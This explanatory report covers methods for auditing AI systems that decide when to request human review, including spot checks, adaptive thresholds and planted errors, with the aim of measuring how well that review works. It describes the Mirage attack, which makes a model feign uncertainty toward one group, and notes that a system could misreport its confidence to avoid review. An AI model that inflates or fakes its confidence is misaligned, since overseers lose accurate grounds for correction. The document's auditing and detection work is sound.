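Random sampling works badly for very rare failures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of AI agents. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If people also read 300 random unflagged transcripts and found no failures, the rule of three would show only that fewer than 1% were bad, which could still mean half a million or more bad transcripts a week. Showing that fewer than one in a million are bad would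 require reading three million transcripts and finding no failures.

### Checking risky cases more often

An auditor can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by checking a larger share of the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 unreviewed cases were just above the request threshold. The auditor checks one in 10 of these and one in 40 of the rest.

| Unreviewed cases | Number | Checked | Errors found | Cases each check stands for | Estimated errors |
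|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 1,000 | 100 | 14 | 10 | 140 |
| Well above the threshold | 8,000 | 200 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

The estimated total is again 180. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between samples, is about 53, compared with 73 for the simple random sample. A simple random sample would need about 570 checks instead of 300 to reach the same standard error.

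Without the weights, 15 errors in 300 checks would wrongly suggest an error rate of 5%, or 450 errors overall. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which studies software that matches patients to clinical trials, uses such weights. Its audit drew about a quarter of its sample from each of four categories, although one category made up 82.1% of all cases and another 4.0%. Each audited case therefore gets a weight equal to its category's share of all cases divided by that category's share of the audit. The weight is about 3.3 for the largest category and 0.16 for the smallest.

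Reweighting works only if every case has some chance of selection, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. An auditor who checks only cases near the threshold will never see an error the system made with 99% confidence, and reweighting cannot correct for that. When the chance of selection is very low, a single error can change the estimate a lot. In the table, a second error among the confident cases would have added 40 to the estimate.

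*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system at Pinterest that uses this method. A model scores images and text that simpler filters couldn't settle, and either passes an item or sends it to a person. People review the items it sends and a sample of those it passes, because without the sample nobody could tell whether the passed items were safe to pass. The system records each item's chance of being in the sample, and the researchers weight each audited item by one over that chance. They cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. The new model passed 42.0% of items without requesting review, up from 20.5% for the previous model, and its estimated miss rate was slightly lower.

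Gao and colleagues add that retraining a model only on the cases people reviewed can make its blind spots worse. The sample is therefore also useful for retraining, because it includes cases the model would not have sent for review.

Checking unflagged cases can reduce errors as well as measure them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food-aid payments. When people reviewed only what the AI flagged, 17 to 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, depending on how many errors the AI detected. When people also reviewed some unflagged cases, 25 to 27 did.

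The usual confidence intervals assume a sample size chosen in advance, so they are not valid if the auditor keeps checking until the result looks clear. Confidence sequences are wider intervals that remain valid however often the auditor looks at the results. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) used them on 30,908 image labels, of which 8.09% were wrong. Its two methods needed a median of 1,394 and 1,539 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. A simple random sample of fixed size would need about 750, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubled the number of checks.

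### Spot checks that adjust the threshold

A system can also use random checks to correct its own request threshold. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, design a policy that aims to let no more than a chosen share *α* of errors escape review. It sends every case whose confidence is below the threshold *τ*, and each of the others with a small probability *γ*. Whenever a reviewer finds an error, the policy updates

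*τ* ← *τ* + *η*(1 − *π* − *α*)/*π*,

where *π* was the chance of sending that case and *η* is a step size. Take *α* = 10% and *γ* = 5%. An error in a case below the threshold (*π* = 1) lowers the threshold by 0.1*η*. An error in a spot check (*π* = 0.05) raises it by 17*η*, which is 170 times as much, because it stands for about 20 errors above the threshold, 19 of which escaped.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape review differs from *α* by at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*) divided by the expected number of errors. With both *η* and *γ* at 0.05, the difference is at most 40 divided by that number, or one percentage point after 4,000 errors. The bound holds even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated or the cases change over time, although poor scores make the policy send more cases for review.

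The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, since 40 errors would allow a gap of 100 points. It also assumes that reviewers are always right. Meeting a target for the share of errors that escape does not necessarily minimize cost, so someone still has to weigh the costs of errors and reviews when choosing *α*.

They tested three versions of the method on recorded data, including 7,040 replies to harmful requests that people had marked as safe or unsafe. The confidence score came from eight judgments by GPT-5.4. The share of unsafe replies that went unreviewed was close to the target. On a second set of 1,361 replies, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, the share was slightly above the target for two of the three versions.

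### Whether review improves the decisions

An audit should also measure how much review improves the decisions. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats this improvement as a causal effect, meaning how much more often the answer is right because a person gave it.

The calculation is simple if the auditor has the system's answer, the reviewer's answer and the right answer for each case sent. Suppose the system was right on 600 of the 1,000 cases it sent, and the reviewers were right on 900. Review then raised accuracy by 30 percentage points on those cases, but by only 3 points over all 10,000 decisions, because people reviewed only a tenth of them. Palomba and colleagues point out that researchers usually report the overall accuracy, which combines how much a review helps with how often the system asks. Under the cost rule, the 30-point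 gain means these requests were worthwhile on average if an error is more than 3.3 times as bad as a review.

Researchers tested seven methods for deciding when to ask, on one synthetic and four real datasets, and analyzed the most accurate method for each dataset. On hate-speech labels, review raised accuracy on the reviewed cases by 29.5 points when the system sent the 10% of cases where it predicted people would help most, but by 1.9 points when people decided every case. The system had evidently picked cases where people had an advantage. On galaxy images, review lowered accuracy when the system sent more than 30% of the cases.

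Sometimes a system sends a case for review without recording its own answer. Hospital software might, for example, pass a scan to a doctor without recording a diagnosis. The auditor can then compare cases just on either side of the request threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If the system requests review whenever its confidence is below 75%, cases at 74% and 76% should be about equally hard, but a person decides the first and the system decides the second. If the final answer is right 88% of the time just below the threshold and 74% just above it, review raises accuracy by 14 percentage points for cases at the threshold.

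This figure also shows which way to move the threshold. If an error is four times as bad as a review, a review must add at least 25 points to be worthwhile. A gain of 14 points means the system is asking about cases it should decide alone, so the threshold is too high. A gain of 40 points would mean it is too low.

On the synthetic data, the method worked as it should. It showed a large loss from review at the threshold when the system sent 80% of cases, a large gain when it sent 40%, and no clear effect at 50–60%, where overall accuracy was highest. On the real datasets, most estimates were too uncertain to be useful because the test sets were small and only cases near the threshold contribute to the estimate.

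The comparison assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. Data can disprove this assumption but can't prove it. A system that is rewarded more for acting alone might learn to report 76% confidence in cases where its real chance of being right is 60%. The cases just above the threshold would then be harder than those just below it, and review would seem to help more than it does. An unusually large number of cases just above the threshold would be a warning sign of this.

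The method also provides no information about errors the system makes with high confidence, and it requires correct answers for cases on both sides of the threshold. It can therefore supplement random sampling but not replace it.

*READY or Not* (2026) describes a way to compare many thresholds without rerunning the agent for each one. If the agent finishes a task before deciding whether to ask for review, an auditor can save one set of finished runs and work out which of them each threshold would have sent to reviewers. But the reviewers' success rate may change with the threshold, because a lower threshold sends fewer and probably harder cases, which reviewers may get right less often.

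### When a review can't supply the answer

Even a random sample doesn't help if a review produces only another opinion. If a loan officer refuses an application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Officers may also rely on things they don't write down, such as an impression from an interview, so the auditor can't assume that refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data then give only a range of possible answers.

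Suppose officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the system would have approved 60 of those 300. Any number of those 60 might have defaulted, so the auditor can determine the system's number of bad loans only to within 60. D'Amour explains a recent method that narrows such ranges with a randomized trial of two ways of deciding, such as two sets of lending rules. Each group of officers approves some applicants whom the other would have refused, so fewer outcomes remain unknown.

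### Unequal request rates between groups

A system may send one group's cases for review much more often than another's, which can mean delay and extra paperwork for the people in that group. But request rates alone don't show whether the system treats the groups unequally, since one group's cases may be harder. If an error is four times as bad as a review, for example, the system should ask for review when its chance of being wrong is above 25%.

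| Group | Request rate | System wrong on reviewed cases | System wrong on sampled unreviewed cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 2% | Requests mostly justified |
| B | 30% | 40% | 2% | More hard cases than in group A |
| C | 30% | 10% | 2% | Many excessive requests |
| D | 10% | 40% | 15% | Probably many missed requests |

Groups A and D have the same request rate, but group D has far more unreviewed errors. Only the random sample shows this difference, and it must include enough people from each group. If a sample of 300 includes 30 people from a small group and no errors are found in their cases, the group's error rate could still be almost 10%.

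Review may also help some groups more than others. Palomba and colleagues found that review raised accuracy on chest X-rays by up to 26.2 points for men, while the gains for women were smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that the system benefits male patients but not female ones, which goes further than the evidence. A significant result for one group and a nonsignificant one for the other don't establish that the gains differ. Showing that would require testing the difference directly.

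### Checking that the uncertainty is genuine

High request rates for one group could also be deliberate. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender alters its model to report low confidence for these applicants, then sends them into a slow review that many will abandon. Regulators see few refusals and a system that appears cautious.

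An attack called Mirage shows that this is possible. It retrains a model normally on everyone outside the chosen group. Inside the group, it trains the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with a little extra on the right one. If there are *C* possible answers and the extra is *ε*, the right answer gets a probability of *ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C*. For a loan with two possible outcomes and *ε* = 0.2, this is 60%. The model still gives the right answer, so checking its accuracy won't expose the attack, but any request threshold above 60% will send nearly the whole group to review.

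The attack does leave a trace in the model's calibration, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies.

| Task | Group made to look uncertain | Accuracy in the group, before and after | Expected calibration error, before and after | Calibration gap at the targeted confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 | 11 points |
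| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 | 9 points |
| Age from a photo | White men | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 | 33 points |
| Object in a photo | Willow trees | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 | 58 points |

Confidential Guardian, the defense, lets an auditor check for this trace without seeing the company's model. The auditor provides a reference dataset with the right answers. The company commits to its model cryptographically, so that it can't swap models during the test. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. The company proves that the committed model produced each prediction, and that the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every range of confidence.

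The test assumes that the reference data include enough people from the affected group, and detection got worse as the researchers removed members of that group from the data. This is a serious limitation, since an auditor may not know which group to look for. The test also assumes that the model was well calibrated before any tampering. Many models that nobody has tampered with are poorly calibrated, so a failed test is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bad intent.

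A calibration gap in a small group can also be hard to see among other cases with the same confidence. In the loan example, the model was right on about 94% of the group, but its target confidence was 60%, a gap of about 34 points. Across all applicants in that confidence range, the gap was only 11 points, presumably because the range also included applicants about whom the model was genuinely unsure. Checking calibration separately for each group would make the gap easier to see.

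Willow trees made up 1% of the images, and changing the confidence on 1% of cases can raise the expected calibration error by at most 0.02. The error rose by almost 0.12, so the retraining probably also disturbed the model's confidence on other images. An attack that avoided this might be harder to detect.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per record for the loan model on a laptop, or about seven minutes for 1,000 records. For the model that estimates age from photos, the researchers estimate 333 seconds per image, or almost four days for 1,000 images. Large language models have far more parameters than either, so the method is practical only for small models at present.

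### Planted errors

The estimate that requests caught 69% of errors depends on reviewers recognizing every error they see. If they recognize only 80%, the requests contained 500 errors, of which reviewers found 400, and the other cases contained 225 rather than the estimated 180. The requests still brought 69% of the errors to a reviewer, but the reviewers corrected only 400 of the 725, or 55%.

Auditors can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting cases with known errors in the ordinary queue, making sure that no planted case takes effect. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The test also needs correct cases, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, uses 45 copies with planted errors and 15 clean ones in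 each set.

It makes sense to put the random sample of unreviewed cases, unmarked, into the same queue as the cases the system sent for review. If reviewers can tell which cases come from the sample, they will expect few errors in them and may check less carefully, which would make the system look better than it is.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a simpler check that needs no planted cases, which is to compare how often reviewers overrule the system with how often it is wrong. Reviewers who never overrule a system that makes errors are catching none of those errors. If the system is wrong on 400 of the 1,000 cases it sends and reviewers change only 150 answers, they missed at least 250 errors.

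Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem suggests measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If a reviewer misses 30% of the system's own errors and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and a test with only planted errors would understate the reviewer's miss rate on real errors by a factor of three. Ghanem expects high ratios when one AI model reviews the work of a similar model, since both may have the same blind spots. The article is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own.

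### Testing the system with constructed cases

Auditors can also construct cases to test the system's requests, which is useful for failures too rare for random sampling to find. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that a system's logs can leave the result extremely uncertain if the situations an auditor cares about differ greatly from those in the logs, and that a few well-chosen tests can help.

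*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 40 healthcare scenarios, with ten versions of each. In some versions a fact is missing, two sources conflict, or a warning sign arrives late. A missed escalation counted as five times as bad as an unnecessary one. The best model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the unaltered cases but missed 32% of the escalations the test required. The other models missed 46% or more. Asking for review whenever a model's stated confidence was low didn't improve the results for any of them.

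They then added a simple program that searched the text for signs of conflict, missing information or danger. With it, the best model missed 24 of 100 required escalations instead of 32, but made 16 unnecessary ones instead of 4. If a missed escalation counts five times as much as an unnecessary one, the eight extra catches add 40 points and the 12 extra requests subtract 12, so the program improved the overall score.

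The gain disappeared when the researchers left out cases with more than one acceptable action. One person decided which action was right in each case, and no clinician reviewed those decisions. The program's three detectors relied on particular phrases and recognized none of the 30 that the researchers reworded. An auditor who reuses the same constructed cases may therefore measure how well developers have adapted the system to the test.

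### Auditing again after a change

An audit applies to one version of a system doing one kind of work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing human verdicts with automated decisions separately for each version and level of risk, and recalibrating after any major change to the agents, their tools, the grading criteria or the workload. Ghanem suggests repeating the comparison between reviewer and system whenever the model behind either one changes.

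Small audits can't reliably detect moderate changes, however. Suppose an update raises the error rate among unreviewed cases from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an auditor needs to check about 1,100 random unreviewed cases from each version. A company that checks 300 cases after each monthly update will often miss such a change.

Running the new version on cases that people have already checked takes less work because the auditor already has the right answers. Differences between the versions are also clearer when both decide the same cases. But the old cases may not resemble new work, so Gao and colleagues use one month's data to choose the threshold for an updated model and test it on the next month's. The model must also pass a shadow test, in which it runs alongside the live system without affecting decisions.

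### What to log and what the rules require

All of these audits require the right records. For each decision, Gao and colleagues' system stores the model version, the score, the threshold, whether the item went to a person, the outcome of any review, and the item's chance of being audited. That chance is easy to forget to record, and nobody can reconstruct it later if the sampling rules have changed. To test the reviewers, a company would also need to record what the system proposed and what the reviewer decided.

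The European Union's AI Act covers part of this for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or lending. Before such a system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, and companies that use it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to override it and being aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties bind a company only once the high-risk rules apply to its system.

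These articles don't limit missed or excessive requests or require anyone to review a random sample of the decisions that people didn't see. A company could keep complete logs and give its reviewers an override button without learning how many errors its system makes without requesting review.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework calls for monitoring a system's performance after deployment, but following it is voluntary. The figures on how few transcripts people review at Anthropic also come from voluntary reporting, as does a similar estimate for OpenAI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates that OpenAI escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' runs for review. Neither company's figures show how many of the other runs should have gone to a person.
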